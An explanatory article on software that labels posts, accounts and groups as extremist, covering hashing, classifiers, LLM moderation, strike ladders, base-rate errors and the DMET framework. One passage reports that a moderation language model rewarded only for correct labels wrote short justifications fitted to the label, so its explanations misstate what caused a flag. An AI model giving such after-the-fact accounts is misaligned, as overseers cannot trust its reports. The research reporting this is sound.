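# Automated classification of extremists online: shifting indicators and the misflagging of mainstream politics

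## How software labels an account or group as extremist

Automated classification of extremists online is the use of software to label posts, people or organisations as extremist. Social media companies rely on it to decide what to remove and whom to ban. Researchers use it to study movements that produce more text than anyone could read, and governments have funded some of this research. *A Survey on Extremism Analysis Using Natural Language Processing* (Torregrosa, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the European Union funded several such projects between 2015 and 2018, the worst years of the jihadist threat.

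All software that labels accounts or groups as extremist relies on indicators, which are observable features of speech, behaviour or connections that it treats as evidence of extremism. For text, Torregrosa and colleagues list heavier use of "we" and "they", a more negative tone, hostile talk about outsiders and the vocabulary of war. Plenty of campaign speeches have all of these, so how useful the indicators are depends on what mainstream speech is like. Mainstream speech here means political speech that is common and lawful in a given place and time, including sharply partisan speech.

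### Posts, accounts and groups

Software can label a post, an account or a group as extremist. If the label on a post is wrong, the writer loses that post. Wrongly labelling an account is much worse, because the writer loses their archive, contacts and audience. A wrong label on a group also affects people who never joined it, because platforms limit what outsiders may write in the group's favour. From here on, "extremist actor" means a person, group or movement that a given system or authority labels extremist, whether or not the label is right.

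Group labels usually come from a list. Under its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram, Meta designates individuals, organisations and networks in two tiers. Tier 1 is for terrorist organisations, including those on two US government terrorist lists, criminal organisations, and groups that spread hatred of people for characteristics such as race or religion. Tier 2 is for armed groups that fight states without targeting civilians, and groups that prepare or advocate future violence. Users may report on a designated group, discuss it neutrally or condemn it, but Meta removes posts by default when the intention is unclear.

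Meta has not made the list public. The Intercept (2023), a news outlet that obtained internal documents, reported that the list had thousands of entries, ranging from terrorists and drug cartels to musical acts, and that Meta had conceded internally that the policy removed more speech than intended. A Meta official told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, that the company had developed its definitions with outside experts. The official said Meta withheld the full list because people would use it to evade enforcement and because of the risk to staff.

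Posts also affect whether a group is labelled extremist. The behaviours by which Meta recognises a hate entity include "repeated use of hate speech", which the policy doesn't quantify, and praise for other designated groups. Once a group is on the list, new posts in its favour become violations, which can count against whoever wrote them. Meta has a process for making designations, but much of the record behind them probably comes from software, since automated tools find most terrorist content on the large platforms. Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells report in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online* that Facebook detects roughly 98% of such content before any user reports it. A misclassified post can therefore contribute to a group's designation, which can then cause other people's posts to be treated as violations.

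### The methods

The simplest method is matching, in which software converts an image or video into a short string of data, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of material that human reviewers have already judged to be terrorist. With a cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, so evasion is easy. Platforms therefore tend to prefer perceptual hashes, which capture the patterns a viewer would notice and give similar images similar values. Perceptual hashes still miss some copies. In the 24 hours after the 2019 Christchurch attacks, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies of the attacker's video at upload and removed another 300,000 afterwards, partly because more than 800 visually distinct versions were circulating.

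Companies share hashes through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. According to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), seven platforms joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic. Matching rarely mistakes a partisan for an extremist, because it finds only copies of known material. Its typical error is to miss context, since a clip has the same hash in a news report as in a recruitment channel.

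Trained classifiers can also assess material that has not been identified before, and most misflagging of mainstream speech starts with them. Human reviewers label a large set of posts, and training then sets the weights, which determine how much each indicator counts towards the overall score. (In a modern neural network no single number represents a given phrase, but adding the phrase still changes the score.) The system flags a post, or acts on it, when the score reaches a threshold. Macdonald and colleagues describe a Facebook tool that uses two thresholds for posts that may signal support for Islamic State or al-Qaeda. The company automatically removes posts with very high scores and sends other high-scoring posts to human moderators first.

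The weights a classifier learns can be no better than the labels on its training examples. Some researchers have gathered examples by searching for telltale words, such as the titles of Islamic State magazines. Others have collected everything that openly supportive accounts posted. The second shortcut includes remarks about football and the weather unless somebody removes them, and for many datasets researchers have checked only some of the posts or none.

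Classifiers can also work on accounts directly. *Predicting online extremism, content adopters, and interaction reciprocity* (2016), a study of Islamic State accounts on Twitter, found that the ratio of retweets to tweets, the average number of hashtags and the number of tweets were consistently among the strongest predictors. *Detection of Violent Extremists in Social Media* (2019) attempted the task with a little information from the handle, profile and content. Retweet ratios and hashtag counts don't measure ideology, so a diligent campaign volunteer might score high on both.

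Network methods use an algorithm to sort users into communities by their links, then treat a user's place in a community as evidence about that user. *Down the Rabbit Hole* (Govers, Feldman and colleagues, 2021), a review of 51 studies, calls this the "who-knows-who" approach. A weakness is that reporters, researchers and worried relatives also have links to extremists. A narrower use of network methods is to catch people who return after a ban. *Finding Online Extremists in Social Networks* (2016) attempted this by estimating whether two accounts belonged to the same person.

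The newest method hands a large language model a written policy and asks whether a post breaks it. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, call this "policy-as-prompt" and cite OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that takes a developer's policy and returns a label with an explanation. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe a version from inside Meta. Their prompt joins an instruction, the policy and the post, and the example they print adds the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model writes out its reasoning, gives a yes or no, and attaches a probability. The system then counts the post as a violation if

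P(violation | prompt) ≥ τ,

where τ is the threshold, which engineers set on a separate batch of labelled examples to hit their targets for missed and mistaken flags.

The threshold τ was hard to set because the model's probabilities cluster near zero and one. This happens because its reasoning has usually determined the answer before it gives one. Liu and colleagues smoothed the probabilities by averaging over many sampled chains of reasoning for the same post. They also found that a model rewarded only for correct labels cut its explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and tended to write justifications to fit the label. An explanation attached to a flag may therefore be a poor guide to what caused it.

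Policy-as-prompt is attractive because a moderator can change a rule by editing a sentence, without retraining the model, but this flexibility also makes the results fragile. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions about identical content, and proposes storing past decisions and deciding each new post by a vote among the most similar ones. Neumann and colleagues add that the moderation prompt ranks below the instructions built in by the model's developer, so the policy does not work as a hard rule. Platforms are still moving in this direction. Meta (2026) plans to deploy more advanced AI across its content enforcement, including for terrorism, over the next few years, while keeping people in a key role for decisions such as appeals against account closures.

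### From posts to an account

Large platforms mostly label accounts by counting strikes. According to Meta, a first strike on Facebook usually brings only a warning. Two to six strikes block particular features, such as posting in groups. A seventh strike stops the user from creating content for one day, an eighth for three days, a ninth for seven days, and each later strike for thirty days. Violations of the dangerous-organisations policy can bring extra restrictions from the first strike, and Meta disables accounts that keep breaking its rules despite the restrictions.

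The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision from the body that reviews Meta's moderation, describes how Meta decides whether to close an account. Strikes lapse after a year. Standard and severe strikes have separate thresholds for closing an account, and a single "egregious" post can get an account closed regardless of its strike count. When users report an account, Meta assesses it as a whole, using its picture, name, strike history and a limited number of recent posts. In the case before the Board, Meta closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that was just below the strike threshold, over two posts that showed a bullseye on a journalist's face. Meta also disabled other accounts linked to the same user. The Board upheld the ban, but noted that Meta's own pages were inconsistent about whether a thirty-day restriction follows five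 strikes or ten.

Requiring several flags would be an excellent safeguard if mistakes fell at random. Suppose, as an illustration, that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts. The chance that five particular harmless posts all draw a flag is then one in ten billion. But mistakes cluster. If a user writes in a dialect that the training data barely covered, or habitually uses a partisan phrase that carries weight, the fifth flag repeats the first mistake and adds almost no evidence. Volume matters too. Somebody who writes 1,000 harmless political posts a year would collect about ten false flags at that rate, enough for the top of the Facebook ladder if each became a strike. (Meta does not apply a strike for every violation, and it withdraws strikes when it finds that it made a mistake.)

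On Reddit, the reliability of a toxicity score depends on who wrote the post. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) classed an account as abusive once it had posted a comment scoring above 0.9 for severe toxicity. Requiring as many as five such comments did not change the results. In samples checked by hand, 72% of the comments flagged at a cut-off of 0.8 from abusive accounts were toxic, compared with 29% of those from other accounts. The study concerned abuse, not extremism, but the arithmetic behind that gap applies to both.

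### Counting the errors

The figures in the next two examples are hypothetical and chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are extremist under the definition in use. The base rate, the share of extremists among all the accounts the system examines, is 0.1%. The software has a recall of 90%, which means it finds 90% of the extremist accounts. Its false positive rate, the share of non-extremist accounts it wrongly flags, is 1%.

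| | Extremist | Not extremist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that the software has flagged correctly. In this example it is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. The other 9,990 are false positives, ordinary accounts labelled extremist. A system with a 1% false positive rate is therefore wrong about eleven of every twelve accounts it flags here, even though it is working as designed. This happens because ordinary accounts outnumber extremist ones by 999 to one, so the software flags more accounts from 1% of the 999,000 ordinary ones than from 90% of the 1,000 extremist ones.

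Accuracy does not reveal this problem. The software in the example is right about 99.0% of accounts, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.9%. Reaching even 50% precision at the same recall would require cutting the false positive rate to about 0.09%. The usual way to cut it is to raise the threshold, but the software then misses more extremists. Lowering the threshold has the reverse effect, which can be abrupt. *Finding Online Extremists in Social Networks* reports that lowering it from 0.782 to 0.668 brought the number of account pairs matched to a single user to 455, with a rapid rise in false matches.

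*Beyond the pale* (2026) searched a sample of the text used to train language models and found about one extremist document in 2,000, half the base rate of one in a thousand used above. That is a lower bound, because the method could not easily recheck documents it had rejected early on. It also describes documents scraped for training, not social media accounts. At a base rate of one in 2,000, the same hypothetical software would have a precision of about 4%.

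Test samples often contain a much higher proportion of extremists than the software would encounter in use. *Predicting online extremism* compared its extremist accounts with an equal number of regular users, which makes the base rate one half. On such a sample, the invented software would have a precision of 98.9%, with the same recall and false positive rate as before. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate.

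### What an indicator is worth

The same reasoning applies to a single indicator. Its diagnostic value is how much more common it is among extremists than among everyone else, expressed as a likelihood ratio:

diagnostic value = P(indicator | extremist) / P(indicator | not extremist)

The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the probability that an extremist shows the indicator. A ratio of 1 means the indicator carries no information, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence against the label.

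Suppose that 20% of extremists use a certain phrase and 0.5% of other people do, a ratio of 40. On the platform above, 200 extremists and 4,995 others use the phrase, so the chance that a given user of it is extremist is about 4%. That is weak evidence alone, but the chance is still about forty times as high as for an account picked at random.

Now a popular politician adopts the phrase, and 10% of other people start to use it. The ratio of extremists' rate of use to everyone else's drops to 2. The same 200 extremists still use the phrase, but so do 99,900 other people, and the chance that a user of the phrase is extremist falls to about 0.2%. Recall is unchanged because a fifth of extremists still use the phrase, so testing the software only on known extremists would not reveal the problem.

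Outdated indicators cause larger errors when a system combines them. The odds of extremism before any evidence are 1 to 999, and each indicator multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, provided the indicators are independent. A well-built score does this by adding weights proportional to the logarithm of each ratio. Two independent indicators with a ratio of 40 raise the odds to 1,600 to 999, a probability of about 62%. If both spread into ordinary politics and their ratios fall to 2, the probability is 0.4%, but software that keeps the old weights will still score the pair as if the probability were 62%. The indicators also tend not to be independent, since people who pick up one slogan from a movement or party usually pick up its others.

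### What can change

Every figure so far depends on knowing who the extremists are, but there is no agreed definition of extremism. Govers and colleagues find two main meanings in use. The first covers belief systems far outside what a society broadly accepts, which can include a peaceful civil rights movement. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, uses the term this way. The second requires support for politically motivated violence against civilians, and large platforms and the European Union lean towards it. Torregrosa and colleagues apply the term to movements "contrary to the democratic and ethical values of a society", which leaves open who decides what those values are.

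Legal definitions are narrower. The EU regulation on terrorist content, as Macdonald and colleagues describe it, covers material that incites, solicits, threatens or gives instructions for a terrorist offence, or that recruits for a terrorist group. It exempts journalism, research, art, education and controversial views in public debate. Much of the content that worries specialists does not meet this definition. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism proposes indicators for "implicit" extremist content, such as coded language, irony and selective use of history, and acknowledges that jurisdictions interpret the law differently. Better scholarship alone is unlikely to produce agreement, because "extremist" is a term of condemnation in politics and whoever defines it also decides whom it condemns.

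With the definition in view, three different changes can make a label go wrong, and each calls for its own repair.

The actor may change, as when an armed group disarms or a protest movement takes up violence. The indicators are as good as before, but the platform needs to revisit its entry for that actor.

An indicator may change in meaning or in how widely people use it, as the phrase did above. This is called context drift, and it includes differences between places as well as over time. Macdonald and colleagues cite Fernandez and Alani, two researchers on AI and extremism, who explain that classifiers' training data come from particular months, so the software treats the names of that period's places and leaders as signs of radicalism. If a town under a radical group's control is later liberated, its name can become a sign of the opposite. Recalibration corrects for drift by resetting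 weights, thresholds or training labels so that scores match current local conditions. The Dynamic Matrix of Extremisms and Terrorism (DMET), a 2021 framework, has adjustable indicators for this reason.

The norm may also change when a law or platform rule changes what counts as extremist. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, Meta announced that from then on it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement on the American right, and Antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement on the left, when the content also contained signals of a threat. The same post by the same writer, with no such signal, could therefore be treated differently in February and April. Training labels from before March then reflect a rule that no longer applies.

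A count of flags does not show which of these changes has occurred. In the phrase example, the number of accounts showing the indicator rises from 5,195 to 100,100, which would look like a nineteenfold surge in extremism on a dashboard. The answer sometimes depends on how extremism is defined. If it means support for violence, a phrase that spreads from militants to a governing party's voters has changed only as an indicator, and voters flagged for using it are false positives. If it means belief outside the mainstream, the spread may also have made the belief mainstream, and some accounts correctly flagged last year would be false positives today.

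## A proposed framework with adjustable indicators

Some researchers have tried to plan for context drift from the start, so that a platform can change how much an indicator counts without rebuilding the system. *Dynamic Matrix of Extremisms and Terrorism (DMET)* (Risius, Blasiak and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most detailed proposals, written by a five-person team from the University of Queensland and the Australian Muslim Advocacy Network (AMAN), a civil society organisation. DMET has four levels, running from ordinary partisanship to terrorism. Each level has its own basket of indicators, whose weights can differ between regions and change over time. The team posted the same text as a preprint in 2023.

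### The case against lists

DMET began as a response to the narrow scope of the industry's shared hash database. In 2021 the database accepted only material from groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, plus footage that perpetrators had made during a few particular attacks. About 93% of its 320,000 hashed images and videos fell under the UN list (GIFCT, 2021). The manifestos of the far-right attackers in Oslo, Christchurch and El Paso did not qualify, because no UN-listed group had produced them and the database took no PDF files. Many of the people GIFCT consulted saw this as part of a wider bias in counter-terrorism, which concentrated on Islamist material and neglected white supremacists. GIFCT asked for proposals and chose several to publish, including DMET.

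Risius and colleagues think lists have deeper faults than a bad choice of entries. They cite a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which concluded that no affordable list can be open to every ideology, valid across borders and quick to update. Risius and colleagues add that the bar for listing a group is high, so a group can do a lot of damage before it is listed. The label is also so stigmatising that listing becomes a political decision, which is unlikely to be reversed if the members later reform. Terrorists also post plenty of material that isn't violent, such as fundraising appeals or pictures of their doctors treating injured children.

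GIFCT itself took a smaller first step. It announced that it would add three categories to the database, one of them for attackers' manifestos.

### Four levels and five types

Risius and colleagues define extremism as deviation from what people in a region consider normal, and they decline to judge the goals of any movement. They order the levels using a definition of radicalisation as change that increasingly justifies violence between groups. DMET therefore combines the two meanings of extremism described earlier, distance from the mainstream and support for violence. The two usually coincide, but most of DMET's difficulties arise when they don't, because a violent idea is popular or a peaceful one is rare.

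The framework's indicators, called "cues", are cognitive (what people believe), behavioural (what they do) or group-dynamic (how members relate to each other and to outsiders).

| Level | Beliefs | Behaviour | Group dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, partisanship | Polarised views; identifying with one group against another | Populist rhetoric, dog whistles, satire, peaceful campaigning | Political grievances, a sense of victimhood, a need to matter |
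| 1, fringe | The in-group is superior; dogma and prejudice | Denigrating the out-group, blaming outsiders, keeping apart from the public, censoring dissent | Norms of purity, supremacy, domination or revenge |
| 2, violent extremism | The out-group is owed less; its exclusion is just | Systematic dehumanisation, frequent hate speech, isolated acts of violence | Rivalry for recognition; unity against a supposed existential threat |
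| 3, terrorism | Civilians are the enemy; killing and dying are legitimate | Promoting or committing physical violence | A division of labour for attacks; glorifying suicide attacks |

Only levels 1 to 3 count as forms of extremism. They differ partly in organisation. A fringe group may have a few members on its edges who advocate violence. In a violent extremist group the leaders advocate it, and a terrorist group has people assigned to carry it out.

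The framework combines each level with five ideological types: right-wing, left-wing, religious, separatist and single-issue. An actor can belong to several types at once. The types are meant to give every ideology the same chance of reaching level 3 and to let the software learn which indicators go with which cause.

The typical examples in each cell of the matrix are less even-handed than the indicators. Right-wing populism and socialism are both at level 0, but for separatists, "seeking self-determination" is at level 1 and "secessionism" is at level 2, the level for violent extremism. The same paper notes that human rights law protects a people's right to self-determination. A party that campaigns peacefully for independence would have level 0 behaviour but a level 2 category name. The paper's trial classification of real groups puts one such party at level 0, so it evidently goes by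 behaviour, but software trained on the category names might not.

### Ordinary words at level 0

To show how the matrix might work on text, Risius and colleagues offer a starting set of words for partisanship, including "we", "us", "reject", "oppose", "donate", "volunteer", "vote", "rally", "justice", "respect", "victim", "crisis" and "threat". A leaflet against a hospital closure that read "We reject this plan, rally on Saturday, justice for the victims" would contain five of them. They accept that there would be considerable noise at this level.

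These words can do harm even at level 0, because the proposed framework would track actors at levels 0 and 1 over time so that platforms can flag suspicious ones to decision makers, or warn them, before they turn violent. The hospital campaigners would then be on a scale that ends in terrorism because they used words that nearly everyone in politics uses. The diagnostic value of "we" for extremism, as defined earlier, is close to 1.

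The starting words also overlap with the levels above. "Threat" is a level 0 word, and seeing the out-group as an existential threat is a level 2 indicator. "Martyr" is on the level 1 list, beside "hero", "villain", "traitor", "always" and "never". Level 3 distinguishes active martyrdom, meaning a suicide attack, from passive martyrdom, meaning readiness to die for one's values, which the framework does not class as terrorist. A person can usually tell these uses apart by reading the rest of the sentence, but a word count can't, and the uses can be up to three levels apart.

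The authors describe the transition between levels 0 and 1 as more fluid than the others, and acknowledge that mainstream parties in some places behave in the ways they ascribe to fringe groups. To address this, they would let platforms openly "dial down" an indicator, such as derogation of the out-group, where it is widespread in mainstream politics.

### Dehumanisation as the dividing line

The boundary between levels 1 and 2 matters more, because it separates non-violent from violent extremism. Risius and colleagues draw it at dehumanisation, which they treat as a form of violence even when nobody is physically hurt. They reason that dehumanisation removes people's moral objections to harming others. They claim that genocides and atrocities typically require it, not that it always leads to violence.

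They distinguish dehumanising language from dehumanising discourse. Dehumanising language presents people as animals, insects, filth, disease, objects or supernatural threats, in circumstances where a reasonable person would conclude that the aim was to make them seem less deserving of protection. Dehumanising discourse builds up as an actor gives a particular audience a steady selection of items, each of which may be a true news story, suggesting that a group pollutes society, lacks human feeling, acts together to cause mortal harm or deserves collective punishment.

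AMAN studied five actors whose blogs and pseudo-news drew explicitly dehumanising comments from readers on Facebook and Twitter. All five used headlines that tied a wide range of people to the same religious identity and paired them with violent verbs. The most successful actors avoided slurs, which kept them respectable and helped them escape detection. A system that looks for explicit terms would therefore tend to miss the most effective material and probably flag angry commenters instead.

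Measuring the second form automatically is still hard. According to *Beyond the Explicit* (2025), standard classifiers may miss dehumanisation that is implicit, metaphorical or expressed as moral exclusion. The project collected more than 490,000 candidate passages from X and Reddit, had at least three people annotate each of 16,000 passages, and compared 14 detection methods. *A Multidimensional Computational Analysis of Dehumanization in Incel Discourse* (2026) used five separate measures to analyse 10.3 million posts from forums for "incels", men who define themselves by their lack of sexual relationships. The measures were negative evaluation, moral disgust, comparison with animals, denial of a person's mind and denial of their agency. A single weight for "dehumanisation" in a scoring system would have to cover all five.

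### From indicators to a score

The mechanism in the DMET paper is a plan, with no published weights or cut-offs. Regional experts would set the initial parameters. Somebody would then have to build a labelled dataset from scratch, because the authors expect that software left to find its own patterns in such ambiguous material would mislead. To get enough examples, they suggest collecting posts from groups that experts have already identified. The classifier would then again depend on a list of extremist groups, this time as the source of its training data. This also risks the problem described earlier, in which an extremist's remarks about football become training examples of extremism.

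Each indicator is linked to a level by probability. A fringe group often denigrates outsiders, but not always, and it may also show some level 2 behaviour. The software therefore looks at how indicators are distributed over many posts. An explicit call to violence, or a post from an already identified terrorist organisation, could determine the level on its own. In most cases a group's label would become more certain gradually, with an uncertainty score that the platform can see. Under the proposal, the scores of posts and groups would influence each other. This makes good use of scarce evidence, but an early mistake about a group could bias the scores of everything it posts afterwards.

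The cut-offs between levels come from receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. For every possible cut-off, an analyst calculates the recall and false positive rate on labelled data and plots one against the other. A score no better than chance gives a diagonal line, while a good score gives a curve that bends towards the corner where recall is high and false positives are few. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen extremist item scores higher than a randomly chosen non-extremist one. The analyst then picks a cut-off from the curve, often the one where recall exceeds the false positive rate by the most.

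The invented figures below are for the same platform as before, with 1,000 extremist accounts among 1,000,000.

| Cut-off | Recall | False positive rate | Difference | Extremists flagged | Others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% | 55 points | 950 | 399,600 |
| 2 | 80% | 10% | 70 points | 800 | 99,900 |
| 3 | 50% | 2% | 48 points | 500 | 19,980 |

The usual rule for choosing a cut-off ignores the base rate. It selects 2 as the best cut-off, although more than 99% of the accounts flagged at that level are not extremist. Risius and colleagues don't specify how to choose the cut-off. They draw their levels as a row of bell curves, but warn that this shape needs testing and that the extreme groups are probably smaller in reality. If those groups are smaller, cut-offs chosen on a balanced sample would be too low for a whole platform.

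The authors suggest using regression to decide which indicators to weight more or less heavily. This statistical method estimates how much each indicator raises the odds of a label when the others stay the same. An indicator with a large regression weight separates the levels well, and one with a weight near zero hardly helps.

A platform might lower an indicator's weight for two different reasons. It may find, on fresh local data, that derogation no longer separates extremists from ordinary partisans, in which case the lower weight is a correction. Or it may decide to tolerate derogation because local politicians use it and would object. The paper allows for both, and gives as an example a local profile that tolerates hate speech against a particular group because it is normal there. Because the new weight would look the same in either case, a platform would have to publish its reason as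 well as the number.

The authors expect errors to be frequent at first and to fall as the system learns a region. Accuracy would then decline as the indicators shifted, until the system relearned them, so the authors call for re-evaluation at fixed intervals. They also want extensive human oversight, especially early on, because software handles irony, sarcasm and subtle dehumanisation poorly.

Lastly, a platform could always count UN-listed groups as terrorist, and could exempt state bodies, parties to an armed conflict under the laws of war, or movements acting in self-defence. The authors hope platforms will disclose and explain each exemption, but the design doesn't require this.

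### What turning down one weight does

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that us-them language has a weight of 0.5, derogation of an out-group 1.5 and a dehumanising term 3, and that the system flags any post that scores 2 or more. A supporter of the governing party writes a post that sets "us" against "them" and insults the other side. The post scores 2, so the system flags it. The platform decides that such posts are a normal part of political argument there and cuts the weight for derogation to 0.5.

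| Post | Indicators | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party supporter | Us-them, derogation | 2.0, flagged | 1.0, released |
| Extremist, first post | Us-them, derogation | 2.0, flagged | 1.0, released |
| Extremist, second post | Derogation, dehumanising term | 4.5, flagged | 3.5, flagged |

The change removes the flag from both the party post and an extremist post with the same two indicators. No choice of weights could have separated them, because their indicators are identical. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on volume. If 5,000 party posts and 50 extremist posts share the pattern, the platform avoids wrongly flagging 5,000 posts but misses 50 extremist ones. If the numbers are closer, it may prefer to pay human reviewers or look for another indicator that distinguishes the two.

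Raising the threshold to 2.5 would have released the same two posts, but it is less precise. If the framework had a fourth indicator, talk of revenge, with a weight of 1.5, a post with us-them language and talk of revenge would score 2.0. The higher threshold would release that post too, whereas cutting the weight on derogation would leave it flagged. The best argument for adjustable indicators is that a platform can correct an outdated one and keep the rest.

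The second extremist post stays flagged only because it contains a dehumanising term. An actor like those AMAN studied, who knows to avoid such terms, would write only posts like the first.

### The argument over dehumanisation

The five authors agreed about derogation but disagreed about dehumanisation. All of them condemn dehumanisation in any context, and without regional adjustment DMET would put a mainstream group that engages in it at level 2. Some believed a platform could move such speech down to fringe or partisan where it was openly and demonstrably the local norm. AMAN held that platforms should avoid doing this in any region, because international law obliges them not to contribute to incitement to genocide.

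Their test case was Simon Lokodo, Uganda's minister for ethics and integrity, who defended a plan to introduce the death penalty for some homosexual acts and alleged "massive recruitment by gay people in schools". They think these statements could trigger a level 2 classification. They also suggest that platforms might exempt such a minister because of his office, since these views are mainstream in the region.

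Those who favoured flexibility made the practical point that deleting posts may achieve less than other ways of challenging dehumanisation when politicians and state offices promote it. But according to the paper, the danger to the targets is no smaller when powerful people are speaking, and may be greater. If a system's scores are meant to reflect danger, the popularity of a view is a poor reason to lower them.

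Much of this disagreement seems to come from treating lower weights and exemptions as equivalent. If the platform in the example cut the weight on dehumanising terms from 3 to 1, a post combining such a term with us-them language would drop from 3.5 to 1.5, and the system would release all these posts in the country, whoever wrote them. The posts would also disappear from the platform's statistics. If the platform exempted the minister instead, the minister's post would still score 3.5, and the platform would explain why it didn't act. An exemption is unfair in another way, because a citizen who repeats the minister's words loses the post and the minister doesn't, but the record stays accurate and outsiders can dispute the decision. AMAN's objection is much stronger against lower weights than against disclosed exemptions.

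Jabri-Markwell, one of the five, has since published *A guide to the Dehumanisation Framework*, which leaves no room for local norms about which groups people may dehumanise. Its twelve principles protect every group with a characteristic covered by Australian hate speech law. The framework also protects speech against governments, armies, states, and political ideologies and their adherents. Under the framework, decision makers should consider context and prefer education, warnings and dialogue where appropriate, so the response can vary but the definition does not change.

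The definition of dehumanisation has also broadened. Jabri-Markwell counts portraying a group as "primitive, inferior" or incapable of equal achievement as dehumanisation, whereas DMET lists belief in the out-group's inferiority as a level 1 indicator. A platform that used the newer definition in the older matrix would reclassify a good deal of speech from non-violent to violent extremism.

### Can a relative measure see a majority's extremism?

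An obvious objection to DMET is that if extremism means deviation from the local norm, a society in which most people hold violent views has no extremists. The DMET paper partly concedes this, saying that a mass protest movement that includes violence against the police and the state may be so large that regional standards do not mark it as extreme.

Their treatment of One Nation, an Australian right-wing populist party, shows the same thing at the bottom of the scale. The party won 10.27% of the 2019 Senate vote in Queensland, about double its national share. Risius and colleagues suggest that it may count as partisan in Queensland and fringe nationally. The same speech would get different labels depending on whether the platform took the state or the country as its region, and they don't specify how large a region should be. The objection succeeds in this case because votes decide the label,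 which the indicators are supposed to do.

The criticism that DMET overlooks a majority's extremism is less convincing at the higher levels. Calls to violence and dehumanisation put an actor at level 2 or 3 by default, however many people agree with them. DMET also covers governments, which many legal definitions of terrorism leave out. Before any adjustment, it would therefore detect more of a majority's extremism than the lists it was meant to replace, and the problem arises only when a platform lowers the weights.

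However, the learning mechanism could do that without anyone deciding to. The paper proposes weighting each indicator by how well it separates groups in its own context. Suppose that in two countries, 90% of violent extremists use dehumanising language about a minority. If 1% of other people use it in the first country, the likelihood ratio there is 90. If 60% of other people use it in the second, the ratio is 1.5. A score built on logarithms would give the indicator about eleven times less weight in the second country, because such language is a poor way to pick out extremists there. AMAN's position would require somebody to fix that weight by hand, and the system would then flag most of the population. Mass removal would hardly be practical, so a platform would need some other response.

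The opposite error, flagging people who are not extremists, affects minorities. Risius and colleagues say they want to avoid stigmatising people whose views merely differ from the majority's, and mention radical veganism. Yet keeping apart from the public, censoring deviant views and pursuing purity are level 1 indicators. A strict but peaceful religious community might show all three, and the less common its way of life, the further it would be from the norm. Turning down indicators where they are common would not protect such a community, because its habits are rare.

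### What anyone has tested

The authors do not appear to have published an empirical test of DMET since 2021. *The Digital Augmentation of Extremism* (Risius, Blasiak and colleagues, 2024), which four of the five co-wrote, reviews other people's research on online extremism and does not test the matrix. The idea of a continuum has been studied for longer. Hartung, Klinger and colleagues ranked German Twitter profiles by degree of right-wing extremism, scoring each profile by the labelled profiles it most resembled, and reported robust performance. Other work, such as *Unifying the Extremes* (Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2025), has looked for traits common to many ideologies.

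*Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists* (Ebner, Kavanagh and Whitehouse, 2023) is the closest thing to a test of weighted indicators with published numbers. It scored six online groups for violence risk on twelve indicators, using weights from an earlier study that compared manifestos by people who went on to commit terrorism with non-violent manifestos. Four indicators make up 0.54 of the total weight: dehumanisation, justifying violence, calling for or announcing it, and "identity fusion", in which a person's identity merges with the group's. Slurs, demonisation and the belief that peaceful means are hopeless share 0.25. The remaining 0.21 goes to five indicators that did not differ significantly between the two kinds of manifesto, such as belief in an existential threat. This category's share is that large partly because half of each category's weight depends on how many indicators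 it contains.

The scores are consistent with what the groups did. Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum whose members took part in terrorism, scored 88. Two chat servers linked to the violent 2017 rally in Charlottesville scored 36 and 28, and a far-right server with fewer known links to violence scored 18. A football forum scored 4 and a Mormon forum 1. The published bands are below 10 for low risk, 10 to 30 for medium, 30 to 70 for high and above 70 for very high. The server that scored 28 is nevertheless listed as high risk, so the paper does not apply its cut-offs strictly, even with only six cases.

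The study by Ebner and colleagues provides limited evidence about mainstream speech for two reasons. Its word searches produced a very high number of false positives, which the researchers removed after checking samples by hand, so the scores depend on human review as well as software. The comparison groups, football fans and Mormons, also do not talk mainly about politics, and they rarely call opponents enemies of the nation, as party activists sometimes do. The study shows that the index can distinguish neo-Nazis from football fans, but not how it would score a heated party forum.

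They also cite Scrivens's study of Stormfront, another neo-Nazi forum, in which users who had been violent posted less about both ideology and violent mobilisation than non-violent users did. This finding poses a difficulty for any scale like DMET's, which ranks actors higher when their language is more violent.

Letting a computer choose the indicators does not solve this. *Risk Matrix for Violent Radicalization* analysed all 79 variables in a database of people radicalised in the United States, found that 19 were critical, and predicted violence with 86.3% accuracy. It compared violent radicals with non-violent ones, so the figure does not measure how the method would classify an ordinary partisan. The categories also remain loose. In *Towards a More Systematic Classification of Non-Institutional Far-Right Actors*, Bruns (2026) reports on Heidi Schulze and Kilian Bühling's systematic review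 of how researchers classify far-right ideology from online traces, and notes that the actors are still diverse and somewhat underdefined.

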